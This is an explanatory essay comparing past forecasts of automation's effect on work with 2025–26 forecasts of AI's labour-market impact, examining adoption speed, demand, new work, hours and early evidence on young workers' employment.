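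They calculate that churn from 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any decade since the 1970s, but leave open whether the faster pace will last. The figure is higher partly because it covers twelve years and the others cover ten. If shares drift steadily in one direction, two extra years add a fifth to the total. The period also includes the pandemic, and churn from 2010 to 2019 had been among the lowest on record.

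### The forecast that services would grow

One long-range forecast, that employment would shift to services, proved broadly correct. Colin Clark argued in *The Conditions of Economic Progress* (1940) that as countries grew richer, workers would move from farms to factories and then to services. Jean Fourastié reached a similar conclusion in *Le Grand Espoir du XXe siècle* (1949) by comparing how fast technology improved each kind of work. In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), Daniel Bell expected that most people would work in services and that professional and technical workers would grow in number and importance.

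In the United States, blue-collar work fell from about 40% of employment in 1960 to 20% in 2010, according to Deming and colleagues. Professional occupations, which include managers, teachers and doctors, grew from less than 10% in 1880 to about 45% in 2024. Since 1970, their growth has fully offset the decline in blue-collar jobs.

The argument needs only two facts, and both push in the same direction. Suppose 50 people make goods and 50 provide services, and output per worker doubles in goods but doesn't change in services. If customers go on buying the two in the same proportions, both outputs can rise by a third, and the workers divide as follows:

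goods: 50 × 1.33 ÷ 2 = 33 workers

services: 50 × 1.33 = 67 workers

Richer people also want relatively more services. Clark built on the German statistician Ernst Engel's 1857 finding that richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. In the same example, if purchases of services grow 25% more than purchases of goods, only 29 workers are left making goods and 71 provide services. People who can afford it want to live longer and learn more, so they buy more health care and education. ITIF adds that a class of thirty still needs a teacher, and the United States had 39% more school teachers in 2015 than in 1980.

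Forecasters could predict the shift of employment to services without knowing which machines anyone would invent, as long as they knew that technology improved goods faster than services and that demand for goods would slow first. They could get the timing wrong and still get the direction right, and shares of employment are less sensitive to recessions than totals. Fourastié's own forecasts are the best evidence that it mattered how much a forecaster had to judge. To forecast the growth of services, he had to judge what people would buy as they grew richer. To forecast a working life of 40,000 hours, he also had to judge how much of their new income they would give up for free time, which he overestimated.

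Bessen points out a limit in Clark's reasoning. Clark treated clothing as a necessity, on which people spend a shrinking share of their income, but nineteenth-century Americans bought cloth as if it were a luxury. Anyone applying his argument to weavers in 1820 would have expected decline just before a century of growth. The argument worked from 1940 because people in rich countries had by then met many of their needs for food and cloth. The economist William Baumol later attributed the growth of services to their slower productivity growth, as Fourastié had, and his explanation has a similar gap. From the mid-nineteenth century, productivity rose 2.3% to 2.6% a year on American grain farms, almost as fast as the 3% in cotton mills and steelworks, yet workers moved into the mills in large numbers.

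The forecast was also too broad to help anyone choose an occupation. Services include tellers, typists and shop assistants. The share of employment in office and administrative work fell by 12% in one decade and by 22% in the next, which ended in 2022, while the service economy as a whole kept growing.

### Where each forecast held or failed

A forecast of work depends on what machines will be able to do (capability), how quickly firms will use them (speed of adoption), how much people will buy (demand), what jobs will appear (new work) and how many people will want them (labour supply). Forecasts of hours also depend on how workers divide their gains between income and leisure, and forecasts of total employment also depend on the business cycle. Several forecasts were wrong about more than one of these, so the table involves some judgement. The forecasts were wrong most often about demand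 and less often about capability.

| Forecast | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Division of gains | Growth of incomes |
| Seligman, 1954, and First National City Bank, 1957 | Division of gains | Growth of productivity |
| Simon, 1960 | Capability | Demand and new work, which kept people employed |
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Demand; speed of adoption | Lasting hardship for some displaced workers |
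| Fourastié on working lives, 1965 | Division of gains | Direction of the change in hours |
| National commission, 1966 | Business cycle; labour supply in the 1970s | Speed of adoption |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Division of gains; capability outside computing | Capability in computing |
| Nora and Minc, 1978 | Demand; speed of adoption | Eventual cuts in bank staff |
| Jenkins and Sherman, 1979 | Demand; new work | High unemployment for a few years, mostly from the business cycle |
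| GMENAC on doctors, 1980 | Demand | Labour supply |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1986 | Demand; speed of adoption in offices | Growth of professional work |
| National Science Foundation study, late 1980s | Labour supply; demand left out | None |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Demand; new work | Falling share of American jobs in factories |
| BLS projections, 1960–2024 | Business cycle for totals; speed of adoption for office and sales work | Long trends in farming, production and health care |
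| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Capability in creative work; demand left out | Capability in routine work |
| BLS on bank tellers, 2014 | Speed of adoption of mobile banking | Direction |
| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | Demand for scans; the rest of the radiologist's job left out | Capability in reading images, though later than he expected |
| Clark, 1940, Fourastié, 1949, and Bell, 1973, on services | Detail within services | Demand |

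## Forecasts of AI and work made in 2025 and 2026

Current forecasts for the American labour market range from slow growth in jobs to unemployment of 10 or 20%. Very few have reached their target dates. Until they do, the best way to judge them is by how each forecaster handled the questions that earlier forecasters got wrong: how fast firms adopt machines, how much more people buy when prices fall, what new work appears, and how workers divide their gains between pay and free time.

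### Warnings and promises from executives

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). He also suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% in the same period. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites that warning along with two others that give no date or number. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear while society grows far richer, and Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase says that AI "will eliminate jobs".

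Amodei's warning is easier to check, although he said only that it "could" happen. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, slightly more than the recession of 2007–09 did. The number of entry-level office jobs would have to fall by 13% a year to halve in five years.

Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked official survey data for June, July and August 2026. They found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result didn't change when they counted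 graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking, although this added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Other executives have promised shorter hours. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that work would be optional in ten to twenty years, and Dimon guessed that people in rich countries would work three and a half days a week in 20 to 40 years. If those days are eight hours long, Dimon's week has 28 hours. Starting from a forty-hour week, the fall it requires is

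ln(40 ÷ 28) ÷ 20 = 1.8% a year, or ln(40 ÷ 28) ÷ 40 = 0.9% a year

Working hours have historically fallen by 0.3% to 0.5% a year across many countries, and they would have had to fall by almost 1.2% a year to reach Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Even under the slowest version of Dimon's forecast, hours would fall about twice as fast as in the past.

Musk's prediction is harder to test because nobody has defined optional work. Work is optional for people who have enough income without wages, like the English gentlemen whom Keynes took as a guide to the future. Even if machines could do every job, whether everyone had such an income would depend on who owned the machines and what governments taxed and paid out, so Musk's prediction is partly a forecast about politics.

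### Employers and official projections

Employer surveys have produced more optimistic forecasts. For its *Future of Jobs Report* of January 2025, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers in 55 economies, according to *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025). The Forum concluded that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Those totals cover every cause of change, including ageing populations and the switch to clean energy, so they don't isolate the effect of AI.

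Employers know their own hiring plans, so their forecasts are useful for a year or two ahead. They know much less about demand across the whole economy or about competitors that don't exist yet. The firms in the Forum's survey averaged about 14,000 workers, so the survey will miss the change if new companies built around AI take business from large old ones.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that total employment would grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, or 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. A year earlier, *Employment Projections — 2024−2034* (2025) projected growth of 3.1% for 2024–34. We can infer little about AI from the small difference between the two projections, because BLS bases total employment mainly on the size of the labour force and assumes full employment.

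BLS assumes full employment, which requires demand to rise in step with output per hour. If AI raised output per hour equally in every industry, BLS would therefore project more output but the same number of jobs. Unequal gains would move workers between industries, but BLS has no data to estimate the differences, so it keeps technological progress in line with the past. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. The projected total isn't evidence that AI won't cause unemployment, because BLS assumes full employment.

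Bureau of Labor Statistics analysts changed their projections for some individual occupations based on judgements about AI, mostly in computing, the arts, business administration, sales, office work and legal services.

| Occupation or group | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners | +41.0% |
| Data scientists | +34.6% |
| Healthcare support | +13.3% |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% |
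| All occupations | +3.5% |
| Production | −0.4% |
| Sales | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

TechInformed, a technology news site, lists steeper projected falls for typists (34%) and data entry keyers (26%). The projected fall for office work as a whole looks mild at 4.0%, or 752,100 of about 18.8 million jobs in 2025. Its share of employment would fall by 0.8 points, from about 11.0% to 10.2%. For 2014–24, BLS projected a fall of 0.6 points, but the share fell by 2.1. If it fell by 2.1 points again, office work would lose about three million jobs, four times the projected number, even if AI did not speed up the decline.

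### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate forecasts of how far AI will advance from forecasts of how those advances would affect the economy, which forecasters usually combine. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed economists, people who work on AI in industry or policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

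The researchers described three states that AI might have reached by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

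The scenarios counted an ability only if an AI system could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. They did not specify how many firms would use such systems. Each respondent estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast every economic measure for 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

The table gives the median forecasts of labour force participation, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

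| Group | People | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 401 | 59% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

On average, economists gave rapid AI progress a probability of 14.0%, moderate progress 47.4% and slow progress 38.6%. If progress is rapid, they expect the economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. Even then, they expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050. Most people who lost their jobs would therefore stop looking for work and not be counted as unemployed. They also expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45%, while the typical household still gets richer.

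The best-known number from the survey is the ten million jobs that AI would remove under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues took the participation rate of 62% in early 2026 and subtracted the forecast of 55.0%, a fall of 7 points. Economists who assumed slow progress expected 59.2%, a fall of 2.8 points, and the researchers treated this as the part that an ageing population and other trends would cause anyway. AI's part is the remainder:

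7 − 2.8 = 4.2 points, and 4.2% × 270 million adults ≈ 11 million people

They rounded this to ten million and attribute roughly half of the fall to AI, though the share works out at 60%. The result depends on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office projects participation of 62.2% in 2050, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Measured from that projection, rapid progress would remove about 19 million people. Measured from the slow-progress forecast, the economists' overall forecast of 58.3% implies that AI removes 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people.

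The economists were also very unsure. They gave an 80% chance that labour force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5% and 61% under rapid progress. At the lower end, tens of millions more people would have left the labour force.

Karger and colleagues then tested the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that forecasters disagree about how good AI will get but broadly agree on the economics. They split the variance of the economists' forecasts into parts. For participation in 2050, 57% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario, 40% from economists expecting different results in the same scenario, and only 0.2% from economists giving the scenarios different odds. For 2030, different expected results in the same scenario accounted for 12% of the variance, and different odds for 0.2%.

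This is good evidence against Cunningham's view, at least for economists, but the 2050 figures probably overstate its strength. The scenarios stop in 2030, and two economists who agree about AI in that year may expect very different machines in 2045. The method counts that difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers also note that each scenario combines thinking and physical skills, so respondents may have pictured different machines under the same label. The gap after 2030 affects the 2030 figures much less, and they support the same conclusion.

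Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, about 3%, finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the responses to correct for this. They also suspect that charts of past data in the survey may have moved forecasts closer to past trends. Respondents in a separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the main sample had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

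### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes a running set of predictions about American jobs. Anyone can enter a forecast, and five professional forecasters with strong records must also explain theirs. The site combines all of them into a median that gives more weight to recent entries. On 6 December 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* showed these changes in total employment compared with 2025:

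| Year | Metaculus median | BLS projection at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +1% | +0.7% |
| 2030 | −0.5% | +1.7% |
| 2035 | −4% | +3.5% |

If both forecasts count jobs the same way, they differ by about 13 million jobs in 2035. Metaculus treats the BLS figure as a rough picture of a world with little AI and attributes most of the difference to AI. That goes a little too far, since BLS has already adjusted some occupations for AI. A recession could also produce much of the difference, since the 2007–09 recession left the BLS projection for 2012 about 14% too high. Metaculus has asked its forecasters what they would expect if the economy kept growing, and if AI stopped improving, but has not yet published a comparison.

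The forecasters expect the largest losses among lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers. Two of their forecasts differ from exposure scores because they include judgements about demand and adoption, which the scores omit. The forecasters expect only a mild decline for teachers, despite their high scores, because parents and schools will want people in classrooms. They also expect robots to replace more warehouse workers by 2035, although these workers have low scores.

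Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster, thinks displacement may be slow even where the technology is ready. His example is photographic film processing, where the number of workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. For Amodei's warning to come true, all entry-level office work would have to shrink as fast. Another professional forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, expected employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, a figure that includes people who give up looking for work.

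The forecasters also expect the working week to become about two hours shorter by 2035. When the hub opened, Metaculus gave the starting point as 38 hours, so the week would fall to 36:

ln(38 ÷ 36) ÷ 10 = 0.54% a year

That is slightly above the long-run international range of 0.3% to 0.5%, and more than twice the 0.2% a year by which the average American worker's week shrank between 1970 and 2015. Under the first set of forecasts, the week would have fallen to 34 hours, a decline of 1.1% a year, which is nearly the pace Keynes forecast.

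The newer figure is plausible. Boppart and Krusell's estimates imply that hours fall by a quarter of a percent for each 1% rise in income, so income growth of 2.2% a year would produce it. But for decades Americans have taken less of their income gains as free time than those estimates suggest, and the recent American trend implies a week only about 45 minutes shorter. Reported hours may also understate the fall in working time. Some forecasters expect "dark leisure", in which people use AI to finish their work early and stay at their desks doing something else.

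### Evidence from the first years

The strongest sign of an effect so far concerns young workers. Since 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have used records from ADP, a payroll company. In their August 2026 revision, they follow firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

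Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure follows from those two numbers:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of other people their age, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls occurred where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly as a helper.

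The researchers suggest that AI reproduces knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what new graduates know, while experienced workers also rely on knowledge gained through practice. This explanation fits the age pattern, but it also complicates long-range forecasts, because firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually have fewer experienced workers.

Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared, Fortune (2026) reports. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) now lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, around the pandemic, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. After the researchers improved their data, estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more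 sensitive to the choice of method. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

They have good replies to some rival explanations. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The exposed group had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just a correction. But a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard is harder to answer. Karger and colleagues report that it found similar falls among young workers, with no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were the main cause, the employers that adopted it should have cut back most.

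Other American evidence is consistent with the payroll data. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that new graduates with the most exposed degrees had employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower early in their careers, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Those moves may help explain why Fairlie and Wu found no rise in unemployment, since a graduate who can't get a programming job and sells phones instead is still employed. A survey of all graduates may also hide the effect by including less exposed workers, such as nurses and teachers. Researchers have also found falls in hiring for young exposed workers in Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

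The Budget Lab at Yale measures how far the mix of occupations across the whole workforce has moved since November 2022. Its researchers write in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that large-scale automation should have reduced employment in the jobs at greatest risk, but that they found broad stability over 33 months. The pace of change resembled that of the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). EconoTimes reports that an update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

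The Stanford and Yale findings are compatible. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 hold one job in twelve and that two-fifths of them work in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall is then

(1 ÷ 12) × 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.6% of all jobs

The mix of American occupations normally changes far more than that in a decade, so a real effect of this size could easily go unnoticed in the total. The comparison with the computer is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the mix of jobs changed slowly at first in the 1980s too, and clerical work then lost a large part of its share of employment over the following decades.

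### The same steps that failed before

| Forecast | Target | Method | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2030 | Judgement of what AI can do | Speed of adoption; demand |
| Dimon | 2045–65 | Judgement | Division of gains between pay and free time |
| Musk | 2035–45 | Judgement of what AI and robots can do | Capability; income without wages |
| World Economic Forum | 2030 | Survey of employers | Demand; firms that don't exist yet |
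| BLS | 2035 | Economic model with adjustments | Speed of adoption in office work; full employment |
| Karger and colleagues' economists | 2030 and 2050 | Survey with scenarios | AI progress after 2030; speed of adoption |
| Metaculus | 2027 to 2035 | Median of many forecasters | Speed of adoption; new work |

The executives' forecasts most resemble the old ones that failed. Amodei gave a number for jobs lost within five years, as Nora and Minc did for bank staff within ten, but he did not estimate how much more people would buy or what else they would do. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11% in 43 months, or 3.2% a year. Halving entry-level office jobs in five years would take a fall of 13% a year, four times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two groups aren't identical, and the fall could speed up, but on this evidence employment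 is falling much more slowly than his forecast requires.

BLS risks making the opposite error. It has usually projected the direction of change correctly but underestimated its size, especially in office work, and its new projections rely on the assumption that caused those errors.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues most often cited adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth despite capable machines, pointing to the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. Respondents also expected people to use generative AI in only about 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, or 24% if progress is rapid. The Metaculus forecasters also allowed for new jobs and extra demand, and one of them explained why these would be enough in 2030 but not in 2035. These two sets of forecasts deal with the old errors most directly, but nobody has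 a long record of accurately forecasting economic change over twenty years, including people who are good at predicting elections.

### Whether the old record applies

The first reason to trust the record is that firms need time to reorganise. Metaculus reports that only 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. A firm that wants to replace its claims department with software has to connect the software to its records, decide who answers for mistakes and satisfy its regulator. Even elevator operators kept their jobs for decades after self-service elevators appeared.

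Demand and new work support the same conclusion. If legal advice or software gets cheaper, people may buy much more of it, as they did with cloth for a century. Professional forecasters on Metaculus also cite the "O-ring" idea, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job fails whenever any part of it fails, a person who does the part that AI can't do becomes more valuable as the other parts get cheaper.

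These arguments weaken as the human part of a job shrinks. If AI takes over half of the work in an occupation, each worker can produce twice as much, so customers have to buy twice as much for employment to stay the same. If it takes over 90%, customers have to buy ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times as much. Purchases of cotton cloth did grow that much, but it took a century. At 100% no amount of extra demand helps, which was Leontief's point about horses.

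The argument that new work will replace lost jobs has the same weakness. People filled the jobs that appeared after 1940 because no machine could. A system that learns unfamiliar tasks from written instructions could take some new jobs as soon as they appear. Simon argued from comparative advantage that firms would still use people for the work where machines had the least advantage. Comparative advantage protects employment better than pay. If an AI system can do a task for $5 an hour, and firms can run as many copies as they like, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $5 for the same result. Karger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity growth could exceed 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

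The speed of AI's progress and adoption is a separate reason for doubt. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a well-known programming test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. By late 2026 they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Karger and colleagues' slow scenario for 2030 has in effect already arrived in programming. Generative AI has also spread far faster than electric light did. Nearly half of American workers had used it at work by 2025, though most of them did not use it daily.

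AI may also speed up its own development. AI companies already use their models to write most of their code and to do a growing share of their research. In some economic models, machines automate both production and research, each improvement helps to produce the next, and growth can accelerate without limit. Similar feedback on a smaller scale made the computing forecasts of the 1960s unusually accurate. If AI does speed up its own development, a forecaster who extends today's rate of progress in a straight line would underestimate it.

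None of this makes firms reorganise faster, and the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed add that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Faster progress in the laboratory could therefore widen the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for. But very capable AI could also speed up adoption, because it could do some of the reorganising itself and because a new company with few staff doesn't have to reorganise. Molgaard expects such companies to need several years to displace the old ones, which is slower than Amodei's forecast but faster than the spread of electricity.

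The record of past forecasts is a much better guide to 2030 than to 2050. Few firms can fully reorganize in four years, and most jobs still contain work that AI does badly. Longer-range forecasts depend more on whether such work remains, and the record includes no case in which machines could do nearly everything.

### What to look for by 2030

Total employment will be a poor test of these forecasts, and other measures should distinguish between them better. The Metaculus forecast for 2030 is only about two percentage points below the BLS projection, and an ordinary recession could make either look right. Labor force participation will fall anyway as the population ages, so a rate of 61% would not show which forecast was right.

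| By 2030 | AI resembles earlier technology | AI breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | About 2% a year | 3% a year or more |
| Labour force participation | 61–62% | 59% or lower |
| Unemployment without a recession | About 5% | 10% or more |
| Workers over 30 in exposed jobs | Keep pace with other workers | Fall behind, as young workers have |
| Software developers | Still growing | Shrinking quickly |
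| New kinds of work | Firms hire people for them | Firms use AI for them from the start |

Some of the data that will test these forecasts is already being published. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates employment by age and exposure to AI every month, so a gap that spreads to experienced workers would show up early. BLS projects that computing and mathematical jobs will grow 7.3% by 2035, while Metaculus forecasters expect large losses among developers. Official counts of programmers and developers will test both forecasts. The number of customer service representatives has already fallen, by 130,180 (4.8%) in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald.

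Productivity matters most because, as the national commission argued in 1966, machines can't be replacing workers on a large scale unless output per hour is rising much faster than before. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect productivity to grow 2.0% a year around 2030, or 3.2% if AI progress is rapid. If unemployment rises while productivity grows at 2%, weak demand is the more likely cause, even if employers blame AI. If productivity grows at more than 3% and employment holds up, demand and new work will have absorbed the gains again. Fast productivity growth with falling employment among experienced workers, outside a recession, would be the first strong evidence that the historical pattern no longer holds.
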